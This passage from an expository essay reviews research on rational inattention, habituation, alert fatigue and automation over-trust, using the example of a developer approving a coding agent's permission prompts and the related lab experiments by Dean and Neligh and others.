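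He also acknowledges that for most attacks nobody knows how many users become victims, so the advice's benefit can't be calculated. He turns instead to users' own behaviour, and writes that if it "forms the scales", users have decided that the advice isn't worth following. This doesn't show that they are rational, since people who ignored the advice out of laziness would behave the same way.

Another difficulty is that the number of victims depends on the defences already in place. Herley knew of no case in which a certificate warning had saved a user from harm. But he also observes that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers preferred going without one to triggering a warning. If so, the warnings were keeping attackers from imitating encrypted sites, a benefit that a count of rescued users leaves out. He accepts that certificates themselves are still necessary.

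Herley's calculations also include the effort of checking every day. A rationally inattentive user would check selectively, such as when an email asks for a bank password, and could get much of the protection with a fraction of the effort. Herley similarly recommends that security experts retire outdated advice, rank the rest by importance and aim training at the people most at risk, instead of asking everyone to follow all of it.

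### A budget of willingness

Employees often face security rules they can't officially decline. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow such rules. Their reasons were largely the burdens and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves. Beautement and colleagues propose that people comply up to a threshold, beyond which they comply less. A company should therefore treat compliance as a budget and use it where it matters most.

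This budget consists of willingness rather than minutes of attention. Making employees change their passwords every month takes little time but may use up a lot of goodwill. If one budget covers all security demands, dropping the password rule should make employees read their permission prompts more carefully, even though it frees almost no reading time. If only minutes mattered, there would be no reason to expect this.

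Interviews can't settle whether such a budget exists, because they record the reasons people give, and "I had no time for it" is more comfortable to say than "I didn't care". The argument for a budget may also be circular if the only sign of an exhausted budget is that people have stopped complying. A company could test the idea better by placing an additional, unrelated demand on randomly chosen employees and measuring whether they follow the existing rules less.

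*Comply or die is dead* later analyzed interviews with 126 employees, who described security as conflicting with their productive work. Their accounts make it more credible that effort matters, but they don't establish a threshold. If each demand simply made the next one harder to attend to, people would drop the least worthwhile rules one at a time and give much the same reasons.

### When hiding information helps

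The ranking system in the 200-prompt example helped because it showed the developer which 40 prompts were riskiest, not because it left less to read. Highlighting those 40 in the full list would have worked equally well, provided the developer trusted the highlighting and could skip the rest in no time. Hospitals that have tried removing their least useful alerts also give doctors information, since a doctor then knows that any alert that still appears is more likely to matter.

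Hiding prompts without ranking them is harder to justify. If a person has a fixed attention budget, uses it well and cares about the same losses as the designer, hiding a prompt can't improve their decisions, because they could already ignore it.

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a designer who wants a person to make good decisions but doesn't count the effort of reading. The person does count it, so they stop reading sooner than the designer would like. The designer can't make the person read and can only choose what to show. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that showing everything is always best for the designer if there is only one issue to learn about. With several issues, the designer can sometimes do better by hiding information about one so that the person attends to another.

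In an invented example, 4 out of 100 commands contain an obvious danger and 1 contains a subtle one. The developer loses 100 minutes by approving a dangerous command and 10 minutes by refusing a safe one. Reading the full script takes two minutes and reveals either kind of danger. The designer can add a line to the prompt that identifies the obvious dangers and takes no time to read.

With the warning line, the developer stops the 4 obvious dangers. A command without a warning has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous, for an expected loss of about one minute. Reading it would take two minutes, so the developer approves it unread and misses the subtle danger. Without the line, approving a command unread has an expected loss of five minutes, so the developer reads every script and catches all 5 dangers.

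The designer gets better decisions by hiding the line, but the developer ends up worse off. Reading takes the developer 200 minutes, while the subtle danger would have taken only 100 minutes of their time. Hiding the line therefore makes sense overall only if the subtle danger would also take at least 100 minutes from other people. That could easily be true when the developer's customers, or a doctor's patients, bear most of the harm.

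Hiding a helpful line to make people read is also risky because the designer has to know how much effort reading takes. If reading the script took six minutes instead of two, the developer would approve everything unread once the line was gone, and 5 dangers would get through instead of 1. The same could happen on a busy day, when each minute is worth more.

*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, studies a case in which showing everything is not optimal. Payoffs are quadratic, so the loss grows with the square of the error, as it might for a doctor choosing a dose. They focus on messages that the person is willing to attend to fully. A designer loses nothing by sending only such messages, because leaving out whatever the person would skip doesn't change what they learn. An alert that nearly everyone dismisses unread doesn't meet this standard, even if it is accurate.

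### Adding a machine that sorts

A classifier that checks items before a person sees them supplies the same kind of effortless information that made the ranking useful. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models how a rationally inattentive person responds to this information. In the model, the person's attention has a Shannon cost, while the machine's information takes no effort to absorb and is accurate but sometimes incomplete. The main version treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

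When the model is applied to dangerous items, any item the machine clears is certainly safe. The machine flags every other item, which raises the person's estimate of the danger, and the person then decides how carefully to look. The table uses formulas from Boyacı and colleagues' proofs. In it, 200 of the 1,000 items are dangerous, and the machine clears 600 safe items and flags the other 400. A right answer is worth 1, and attention is measured in the same units.

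| | Dangers missed | Safe items stopped | Right answers | Attention spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy person (λ = 1), alone | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Busy person, with machine | 54 | 54 | 892 | 44 |
| Less busy person (λ = 0.3), alone | 28 | 6 | 966 | 105 |
| Less busy person, with machine | 7 | 7 | 986 | 65 |

Without the machine, the busy person finds danger too unlikely to be worth reading about and approves everything. Once the machine has removed 600 safe items, half of the remaining ones are dangerous, so reading becomes worthwhile. The busy person now spends attention on reading and gets more answers right, but also stops some safe items, which they never did before. The less busy person was already reading everything, so the machine saves them work. This agrees with Boyacı and colleagues, who find more generally that accurate machine input can increase a person's effort, and that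 this happens when the person is most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that adding the machine never lowers average accuracy in this model. Because of the thresholds, the busy person is right about 73% of the time when they read, whatever the prevalence, and they skip reading only when they are already at least that sure. The machine settles some items with certainty, and the person is still right at least 73% of the time on the rest.

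The opposite kind of machine, which blocks some items that are certainly dangerous and leaves the rest to the person, can let more dangers through. Take 1,000 items, of which 500 are dangerous, and the busy person with λ = 1. Alone, this person misses 134 dangers and stops 134 safe items. Now the machine blocks 286 of the dangerous items. Only 30% of the remaining items are dangerous, so the person relaxes and misses 179 dangers, a third more than without the machine. But they stop only 13 safe items, so the total number of mistakes still falls. This is an improvement for a developer who dislikes needless refusals, but not for someone whose data a missed danger would destroy. Boyacı and colleagues also consider a machine whose clean result leaves some doubt, and find that either kind of mistake can then become more common, although overall accuracy still doesn't fall.

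When one mistake is much worse than the other, as with permission prompts, the share of right answers can fall even as the person becomes better off. In the earlier example with c = 1, L = 50 and λ = 10, 5 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. The person approves everything unread, gets 9,995 answers right and loses 250 minutes. If a machine correctly clears 9,500 prompts and flags 500, the person catches 4.7 of the 5 dangers but also stops about 44 safe actions. Right answers drop to about 9,955, but the total loss falls to about 160 minutes, including the 100 minutes of attention the person now spends. A company that judged the machine by the share of correct decisions would wrongly conclude that it had done harm.

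These results assume that the person knows how reliable the machine is and that installing it doesn't change λ. Someone with a fixed budget has to take the extra 100 minutes from other alerts or other work, and the people who are worse off as a result may have had no say in whether to install the machine.

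## Rival explanations and the observations that separate them

In the examples so far, people skipped prompts because reading them would have taken more effort than it saved. Psychologists have studied other reasons why people miss dangers in a long stream of messages. Four of these also fit high override and approval rates, and none requires the person to weigh the effort of reading against its benefit.

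### Four other mechanisms

Habituation occurs even in organisms without a brain. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) gives the example of the plant *Mimosa*, which closes its leaflets when touched but stops if the touching continues. Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises. The response usually drops quickly at first and then levels off. It drops faster if the stimulus is weak or frequent, recovers after a rest, and drops faster still when the stimulus resumes. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) updated the list and added that some effects last for hours, days or weeks. A strong stimulus may cause hardly any habituation, according to *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, so a loud alarm should keep its effect longer than a small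 grey dialog box.

Habituation is also partly specific to the stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber. They did so less and less over half an hour, but when the same action began to switch on a light at the rear, their response rate rose above its baseline. Muscle fatigue or sensory adaptation wouldn't explain this recovery. By the same logic, a doctor who has habituated to one kind of alert should notice an alert that looks different. But habituation spreads to similar stimuli, so unimportant alerts can also weaken the response to serious ones in the same font and colour.

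Vigilance declines with time on a task, so people who watch for rare and unpredictable signals miss more of them as the session goes on. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s with volunteers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is boredom or the strain of sustained attention.

In learned distrust, or the "cry wolf" effect, each false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so people respond less to the next warning. Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about this effect, *Cry Wolf* (1984).

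Over-trust is too much confidence in a machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two forms of it. Complacency means monitoring an automated process too little, and it occurred when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. Automation bias means relying too heavily on a machine's advice, so that people miss problems the machine didn't flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners showed complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

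Over-trust could explain why a developer approves whatever a usually competent agent proposes, but it can't explain why doctors override drug alerts, because a doctor who trusted the alert system too much would obey it. Over-trust would more likely lead a doctor to assume that any order without an alert is safe.

To call someone complacent, we also need to know how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Participants with highly reliable automation at first divided their attention less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. This improvement is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

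### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows how the detection rate should change if only one thing changes and each mechanism acts alone.

| Change | Rational inattention | Habituation | Vigilance decline | Learned distrust | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has more to lose | Rises | No change | Little change | No change | Little change |
| Danger is more common, and the person knows it | Rises | No change | Rises a little | Rises | Rises |
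| Fewer other alerts, with the same share of false alarms | Rises if attention was scarce | Rises | Little change | No change | Rises if the alerts competed for attention |
| A purely cosmetic change | No lasting change | Rises, then fades | Brief rise at most | No change | No change |
| Rest without new information | No change | Recovers at least partly | Recovers | No change | No change |
| Repetition within a session | No change if beliefs and λ are constant | Falls with the number of messages | Falls with time | Falls with each false alarm | Falls while the machine seems reliable |

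Raising people's own stakes is the clearest test of rational inattention, because no other mechanism predicts a large rise in attention. Higher stakes may also keep people alert for longer, but an experimenter can control for this by varying the stakes from one prompt to the next and displaying them. A person is about equally tired for two consecutive prompts, so reading the high-stakes one more carefully must be a choice. If nobody responds to the stakes, the theory may still be correct, because a small increase makes no difference to someone whose stakes are far too low to justify paying attention.

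Cutting the number of alerts is a weaker test, since overload and habituation both predict an improvement. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the two with clinic records. A cosmetic change, such as making the alert window red, is a better test if people are told beforehand that only the colour has changed. Otherwise a rationally inattentive doctor might read the red window once to find out whether it means something new, then ignore it, and habituation also predicts a temporary improvement.

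The effect of rest also helps to separate the explanations, but people can recover for more than one reason. Habituation often recovers only in part. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* attributes this to two memories of the stimulus, one that fades with time and one that the surroundings revive. A doctor who returns from holiday to the same computer may therefore still ignore alerts. Rest also reduces fatigue, and Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that fatigue can make additional attention more costly, so an economist could describe a decline in vigilance over the day as a rise in λ.

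The effect of repetition is hard to measure because responses during a session reflect both what people have learned and the momentary effect of the pace. The paper *Habituation* recommends a common test, in which everybody receives the same stimuli after different training. Rapid repetition usually weakens responses more while it lasts, but Gershman cites an experiment by Davis in which subjects trained at a slow pace responded less on the common test. To compare a busy ward with a quiet one, researchers should therefore give both the same test alerts after the same break, instead of comparing how each ward responds to its own alerts.

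### Distrust as an updated belief

The table lists learned distrust and rational inattention separately, but a person who learns from experience should show both. Suppose a developer starts by believing that 1% of prompts are dangerous, with as much confidence as if they had seen one danger in 100 prompts. After n harmless prompts in a row, the standard updating rule gives a probability of 1/(100 + n) that the next prompt is dangerous. The next table uses the earlier values c = 1, L = 50 and λ = 10, and assumes that the developer always finds out that each prompt was harmless.

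| Harmless prompts in a row | Believed prevalence | Detection rate for the next danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 29% |
| 1,450 or more | 0.065% or less | 0% |

The developer ends up ignoring prompts although neither the stakes nor the effort that attention takes has changed. This looks much like habituation, but the developer's change of mind is justified. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, the chance of seeing 1,000 harmless ones in a row would be about one in 23,000. So a decline in attention over time can't by itself show whether people are numb, distrustful or sensible.

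The explanations also make different predictions when people learn the prevalence from a source they believe. If a developer knows that exactly 1% of prompts are dangerous and that prompts are independent, a false alarm gives no information about the next prompt. A rationally inattentive developer would read prompts as carefully as before. If the developer still becomes less likely to detect a dangerous prompt with each false alarm, they distrust the system more than the evidence warrants or have habituated to the prompts.

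Even habituation may reflect sensible learning. In Gershman's model, an organism estimates how strong a stimulus is and responds with a probability equal to its belief that the true strength exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ((estimate − threshold) / uncertainty),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the estimate is one unit below the threshold. If the uncertainty is also one unit, the response is about 16%. Once repetition has halved the uncertainty, it is only about 2%. During a rest, the organism becomes less certain that conditions are still the same, so the response recovers.

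The table's row about rest separates the explanations only when people have good reason to think that nothing has changed, such as after a coffee break. If the world might have changed over a long weekend, a sensible person should also be more careful on Monday.

Rational inattention and automatic habituation respond to different things. If a colleague mentions that attackers have tampered with a popular software package, a rationally inattentive developer should read the next installation command carefully, even after approving a thousand others. The news would not change a purely automatic response, which depends on what the prompt looks like and how often it has appeared.

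Over-trust is similarly hard to isolate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces several standard findings using a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. These findings include the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of occasionally returning control to the operator. The model includes no comparison of the effort of monitoring with its benefits, so these findings alone can't show that operators make one.

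### Choices split by danger

All these predictions concern detection rates, which can't be inferred from override and approval rates. Suppose two developers each answer 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Approval rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 99% | 80 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 80% |
| Developer B | 99% | 1 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 1% |

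Suppose one developer reads permission prompts carefully and rejects one in a hundred, while another rejects one in a hundred at random. Their approval rates are identical, so a company that recorded only clicks couldn't tell them apart.

The last three columns contain what economists call *state-dependent stochastic choice data*, which show how often people choose each action in each state of the world, here safe or dangerous. Dean and Neligh use two tests that such data must pass if people are rationally inattentive, whatever their cost of attention.

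One test, No Improving Action Switches, checks whether people make the best use of what they have learned. Suppose stopping a safe action wastes 1 minute (c = 1) and approving a dangerous one loses 50 (L = 50). Stopping an action is then worthwhile only if its chance of being dangerous is above about 2%. Of the actions Developer A stops, 80% are dangerous, so A passes. Of those Developer B stops, only 1% are dangerous, so for every 100 stops B saves 50 minutes and wastes 99. B fails, and would do better to approve everything. A developer who approved everything without reading the prompts would pass, because reading nothing can be sensible as long as the developer doesn't then refuse actions at random.

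The other test, No Improving Attention Cycles, concerns how people divide their attention between situations. Suppose a developer works on a test system, where each missed danger loses 10 minutes, and a live one, where each loses 100. Each system produces 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. The developer catches 9 dangers on the test system and 5 on the live one, without stopping any safe actions. The missed dangers lose 510 minutes in total. Swapping the two levels of attention would reduce the loss to 150 minutes. If each level of attention takes the same effort on both systems, the developer's choices cannot be optimal, whatever that effort is.

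The test works here because prevalence is the same on both systems. As Dean and Neligh point out, the general theory does not restrict how behaviour changes with prevalence, because it allows the cost of attention to depend on the prior in any way. Predicting how behaviour changes with prevalence requires a more specific cost function, such as Shannon's.

Passing both tests also doesn't prove that people choose how much attention to pay. In signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, people respond as well as they can to a noisy impression of each item but can't make that impression clearer. Dean and Neligh treat this as a special case of rational inattention in which every other way of looking is infinitely costly. An experimenter can rule out signal detection by adding another option. If the new option makes people choose an old one more often, as Matějka and McKay's theory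 allows, their attention must have changed.

### Can the theory explain anything?

Rational inattention can seem to explain any behaviour. If a doctor ignores an important alert, an economist can say that λ was high. If the doctor had plenty of time, the economist can say that the doctor may have believed danger was rare. If detection drops in the afternoon, the economist can say that λ rose. Dean and Neligh themselves describe the general theory's cost function as essentially a free parameter with many dimensions.

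Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory makes many testable predictions, that data can reject it, and that sufficiently detailed choice data would, in principle, reveal the cost function. This is a good defence of the Shannon version, which has only one free parameter, λ. In the running example, someone who knows the prevalence and catches 94% of dangers at a prevalence of 1% must have a λ of about 10. The same person should catch 36% at a prevalence of 0.1%. If they catch 80%, either the Shannon cost is wrong or something else has changed.

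The reply is less convincing for the general version, and weakest for hospital records, where researchers know neither what the doctor believes nor how much effort attention takes. Maćkowiak and colleagues allow people to have wrong priors, which is realistic but gives researchers another way to explain away a failed prediction. Researchers can limit this freedom by asking people how common they think danger is before observing their choices, and by estimating λ in one situation and using it to predict behaviour in another.

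Maćkowiak and colleagues concede that the theory fits sudden, unfamiliar decisions less well than repeated ones. An experienced driver knows where to look for road signs, but is unlikely to pick out the most useful information if the car ahead bursts a tyre and starts to spin. They cite an experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, which contradicts the Shannon version of the theory. They also accept that forces outside any rational model often drive attention.

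Rational inattention is less of a rival to habituation when it is treated as an "as-if" model, in which people may have arrived at a good strategy through experience or evolution without calculating it. Habituation could be one way this happens. The two explanations then conflict only where an automatic response would be a poor one, for example when the stakes suddenly rise but the prompts look the same.

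### Sensible for whom?

Even if a person's inattention passes every test, it may be bad for others. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are dangerous, and thirty seconds of reading reveals any danger. If a missed danger loses the developer 50 minutes, approving a prompt unread loses three seconds on average, so reading it isn't worth the developer's time. If the company loses 1,000 minutes in all, the expected loss is one minute, and the company would want the developer to read. If customers lose another 10,000 minutes, the total expected loss is eleven minutes per prompt.

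Patients' interests can also conflict with each other. A doctor who spends 100 minutes on alerts and prevents one mild rash has helped one patient, but might have done more good by spending that time on the people in the waiting room.

Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a similar conflict in politics, where people give little attention to facts because they have little at stake personally. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses next to nothing by skipping the details of a policy. If millions of voters skip them, the public may get a worse policy.

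A company can reduce the conflict by making developers answer for more of the harm, but they will then refuse more safe actions too.

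## Laboratory tests of whether people choose their attention well

The most direct way to test the theory is to give people a task with no history of false alarms, in which more effort brings better answers, and then change what a right answer is worth. Dean and Neligh did this with pictures of 100 red and blue balls. In the hardest version, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, and the pay for each answer depended on the true number. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be almost certain, and a few people did count. Participants also had to stay until everyone had finished, so hurrying gained them no free time. Their mistakes therefore mostly reflect how much effort they were willing to make.

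The 2017 working paper reports four such experiments with students from New York University and Columbia University. Sessions usually lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

### An extra option makes people look harder

One experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. In it, 28 students saw pictures with either 49 or 51 red balls and chose between options that earned points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $20. In one version, they could take a safe option worth 50 points or a risky one worth slightly more with 51 red balls and less with 49. Looking closely could gain them at most five points, so they had little reason to do it. In the other version, they had a third option worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which made it valuable to know which picture they were looking at.

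When 51 balls were red, students chose the risky option 28% of the time without the third option and 56% of the time with it. When 49 were red, which made the risky option a mistake, adding the third option barely changed how often they chose it (5% and 7%). This pattern is inconsistent with signal detection theory, which assumes people can't sharpen their impression of the screen, so the students must have looked harder. Only seven students faced each of the four sets of payoffs, but the change went in the same direction in all four.

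### Nineteen times the reward

Another 52 students had to say which of two equally likely pictures they were shown. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, and each student answered 50 questions at each level. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. Only one of the 200 questions counted for payment, so a right answer was worth about one cent on average at the lowest level and 19 cents at the highest.

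In this task, the two general tests of rational inattention become simple. No Improving Action Switches requires that students give each answer at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong. No Improving Attention Cycles requires that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. Of the 52 students, 81% showed no significant violation of either. But even someone who guessed throughout would pass both, so the rise in average accuracy is better evidence that rewards affect attention.

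The students also differed a great deal. Some were close to guessing at rewards of both 5 and 95 points, some were nearly always right at both, and others improved sharply when the reward went up.

The Shannon cost fit these results poorly. It implies that the odds of a right answer are e^(reward/λ), so accuracy at one reward level determines accuracy at every other. The students' 67% accuracy for 5 points implies a λ of about 7 points. With that λ, they should have made about one mistake in 700,000 answers for 95 points, but they made one in four. Fitting λ to their 75% accuracy for 95 points instead gives a value of about 86, which predicts only 51% accuracy for 5 points.

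Averages overstate this failure, because a group in which some people always count and others always guess responds to rewards less than the Shannon formula predicts for one typical person. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared pairs of reward levels for each student separately. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. In the version published in 2023, they report that a more general cost, which allows a more flexible response to incentives, fits their data best.

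Real people therefore probably respond much less sharply to changes in their own stakes than in the earlier Shannon example, where halving the stake raised the threshold for reading thirteenfold. If a company held developers responsible for more of the damage, they would probably read somewhat better, but they probably wouldn't go from catching nothing to catching nearly everything.

### When one answer becomes rare

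Dean and Neligh also varied the prior, which corresponds to the prevalence of danger. They told 54 students how likely a picture was to have 47 or 53 red balls, showed them the picture, and offered $10 for a right answer. The table shows the results as pictures with a red majority became rarer. The two columns on right answers are calculated from the shares Dean and Neligh report.

| Chance of a red majority | Red majorities detected | Right answers | Right answers without looking |
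|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| 40% | 62% | 78% | 60% |
| 25% | 60% | 83% | 75% |
| 15% | 49% | 85% | 85% |

The detection rate fell as red majorities became rarer, which rational inattention predicts. But a person who looked equally hard every time would also say "red" less often when red is unlikely, so the fall doesn't by itself show that students paid less attention. In the last row, looking gained students nothing on average. They were right about 85% of the time, the same as if they had always answered "blue".

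A stricter prediction is that some people should stop looking altogether. Suppose that at even odds, a student's "blue" answers are right 70% of the time. If the cost of attention takes Shannon's form or a closely related one, this student should stop looking once blue is more than 70% likely, and answer "blue" every time. Dean and Neligh calculated this limit for each student. Depending on the odds, between 27% and 35% of students past their limit gave the same answer every time, compared with between 0% and 13% of the others. So some students do seem to stop looking as predicted, but most of those who should have stopped kept looking.

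They may have done so because they had nothing better to do. A developer with a deadline has other things to do, so laboratory tests probably understate how readily people stop reading.

Dean and Neligh also tested the prediction that each answer stays equally reliable when the odds change. Among students who should have kept looking, reliability changed little when the odds moved from 50% to 60%. But at 75% and 85%, their "red" answers were significantly less reliable than at even odds. The prediction seems a fair approximation for small changes in prevalence, but relying on it is risky when a coding agent's dangerous actions drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

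The fourth experiment tested another weakness of the Shannon cost, which treats similar things as no harder to tell apart than different ones. Twenty-three students judged whether there were more or fewer than about 50 red balls, and they made more mistakes when the number was close to 50, which plainly contradicts that assumption. Another 24 students saw a grid in which one letter appeared more often than the others, and decided whether that letter came before or after N in the alphabet. They made no more mistakes with letters close to N than with distant ones. The Shannon cost therefore seems better suited to recognising a symbol than to judging a quantity. This somewhat supports the idea that it fits a prompt with a plain statement of the danger better than one with a raw command, although neither task involved reading code.

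### Whether the budget can stretch

If people have a fixed amount of attention, a higher reward can change what they attend to but not how much attention they have. Caplin, Martin and colleagues devised a test of this in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) and applied it to data from three earlier studies, including Dean and Neligh's.

The test is whether people could have earned more on one question by using the attention they gave another. In the ball experiment, students earned an average of 3.34 points on questions worth 5 points. With the accuracy they showed on questions worth 95 points, they would have earned 3.77. If their capacity for attention were fixed, they could and should have looked just as carefully at the 5-point questions. They didn't, so the extra care must have had some drawback for them.

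For tasks like this one, fixed capacity implies the same accuracy at every reward. The next table gives accuracies calculated from Caplin and colleagues' results. For the last two tasks, where rewards ran from 1 to 100 points, it compares the lowest quarter with the highest.

| Task | Accuracy at lowest rewards | Accuracy at highest rewards | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there 49 or 51 red balls? | 67% | 75% | Yes |
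| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Are three or four of these seven equations correct? | 83% | 84% | No |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Which of five sizes is this angle? | 45% | 44% | No |

The equations were a poor test because students already did well for little reward and there were only two reward levels. The angles are more interesting because looking for longer doesn't help much, whereas a person can recount dots. In their 2026 revision, Caplin and colleagues point to a similar pattern in the shapes task. Between the lowest and highest rewards, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% in the easiest version but only from 58% to 59% in the hardest.

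Raising the stakes therefore helps only if people can turn effort into better answers. A developer who doesn't understand shell scripts won't catch many more of the dangerous ones just because the database at risk is more valuable. Making prompts clearer and giving people more reason to read them may work better together than either does alone.

A model in which people can increase their attention with more effort thus fits most of these tasks better than one with a fixed capacity for each question. But people may still have a fixed amount of attention for the whole session. Each participant in the table's experiments saw both low and high rewards, so they could have saved effort on the low-reward questions and used it on the high-reward ones. Their total attention would then have stayed the same, as it did for the developer with twenty minutes and 200 prompts.

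The dot-counting study hints that people's total attention can grow. Forty-one people played for a $10 prize and 40 others for $20, which doubled the stakes of every question. According to the figures in Caplin and colleagues, average accuracy was about 57% in the $10 sessions and 61% in the $20 sessions. The difference could be due to chance or to who attended which session. A better test would randomly assign people to sessions with only high or only low rewards and give them a second task to see whether their performance on it suffers.

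### Do people know what their attention is worth?

People can attend more closely when the rewards are higher and still misjudge how much attention to give. One way to test for this is to offer them help and measure how much they will pay for it.

For example, suppose a reminder raises someone's chance of finishing a task from 60% to 80%. If the reward for finishing goes up by a dollar, the reminder should be worth about 20 cents more to that person. This holds however hard the person finds it to pay attention, as long as the change in reward is small, because someone who has already chosen the best level of effort gains almost nothing by adjusting it. The experimenter can therefore check whether people value the reminder correctly without knowing that difficulty.

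Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested people's demand for aids to attention in several experiments. In one, the task involved equations in an image, and people could pay to make it easier. In every experiment, people wanted help more when accuracy paid more. But demand always rose less than it would have if they had correctly understood their own attention. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about how much effort attention takes. They also found that experience and feedback don't necessarily remove the error.

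This is a problem for the "as-if" defence of rational inattention, which relies on people learning from practice. It also means that a hospital shouldn't assume its doctors would ask for better alerts if they needed them, because doctors may underestimate how much better alerts would help, especially when the stakes are high.

Practice may help some people more than others. Online chess provides millions of decisions in which players choose how long to think, knowing that time spent on one move is lost to later ones. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, compared the benefit of better moves now with the benefit of saving time for later. Highly skilled players balanced the two. Less skilled players spent too long on their moves, and players with less time left used it less well. If the same is true of permission prompts, an experienced developer on a quiet day may fit the theory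 well, while a beginner or someone in a hurry does not. However, unlike a chess player, who soon finds out that a move was bad, a developer may never learn that an approved command leaked a password.

### Umpires whose mistakes could be overturned

Since 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments have been able to challenge officials' calls on whether a ball landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with a reported average error of 3.6 mm, then shows where the ball landed, and a wrong call is overturned in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 matches with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both groups of matches, so the researchers could also identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

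A mistaken "in" call is usually easy to correct, because reversing it settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the chair umpire still has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision.

After the change, officials called more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues consider this consistent with officials trying harder to avoid mistaken "out" calls, which cause more trouble when exposed. During matches, officials also shifted their close calls away from whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

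The tournaments did not introduce challenges at random, so something else may have contributed to the shift. In the tournaments that Almog and colleagues observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Challenges made one kind of mistake worse for officials personally, relative to the other, and rational inattention predicts that people will respond by making fewer of the first and more of the second. But officials with a fixed ability to see the ball would do the same, so we need to look at accuracy to tell whether they changed their attention. For balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, the mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, but the margin of error includes zero. The estimated improvement was larger for balls hit during rallies, which are slower than serves and give officials more chance to benefit from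 extra care. For serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials generally became careless because a machine could correct them. This is encouraging for systems that check people's decisions afterwards, but few developers approve commands in front of a crowd, as the officials did.

Whether the change was an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2, while mistaken "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both mistakes are equally bad and correcting them has no drawbacks, the officials' response raises the review system's value by about 32%. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the response lowers the value. A company could easily cause a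 similar harmful shift by making developers justify to a colleague every action they refuse but none they approve. They would then refuse fewer safe actions and approve more dangerous ones.

### From an hour of coloured balls to months of prompts

The best-supported prediction is that people are more attentive when they have more to gain from a right answer, at least when looking harder helps. It held in experiments with balls, shapes and dots, and the experiment with the extra option is hard to explain otherwise. People also detect a smaller share of the things they know to be rare, although that result has more than one explanation. The evidence is against the exact Shannon formula, and mixed on whether approved items stay equally dangerous when prevalence changes. People don't seem to choose their attention perfectly, since they undervalue help with attention when the stakes rise.

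These experiments are much less informative about a person who has answered prompts for months. Dean and Neligh told the students the odds, but a developer has to guess how often an agent proposes something dangerous. The rarest picture still appeared 15% of the time, 150 times as often as the dangers in the stream of 10,000 prompts. The students also had little else to do, so even a one-cent question got some of their attention.

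An hour is also too short to show how much habituation adds to inattention. Even so, students in the experiment on rewards were more accurate in the first quarter of the session than later, although the order of the reward levels was random. Dean and Neligh mention learning and fatigue as possible causes of such effects. A model in which attention always takes the same effort can't explain the drop. If people's attention slips within an hour when they are paid for right answers, it could slip much further over months of prompts that almost never matter.

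## Security warnings in the laboratory and in use

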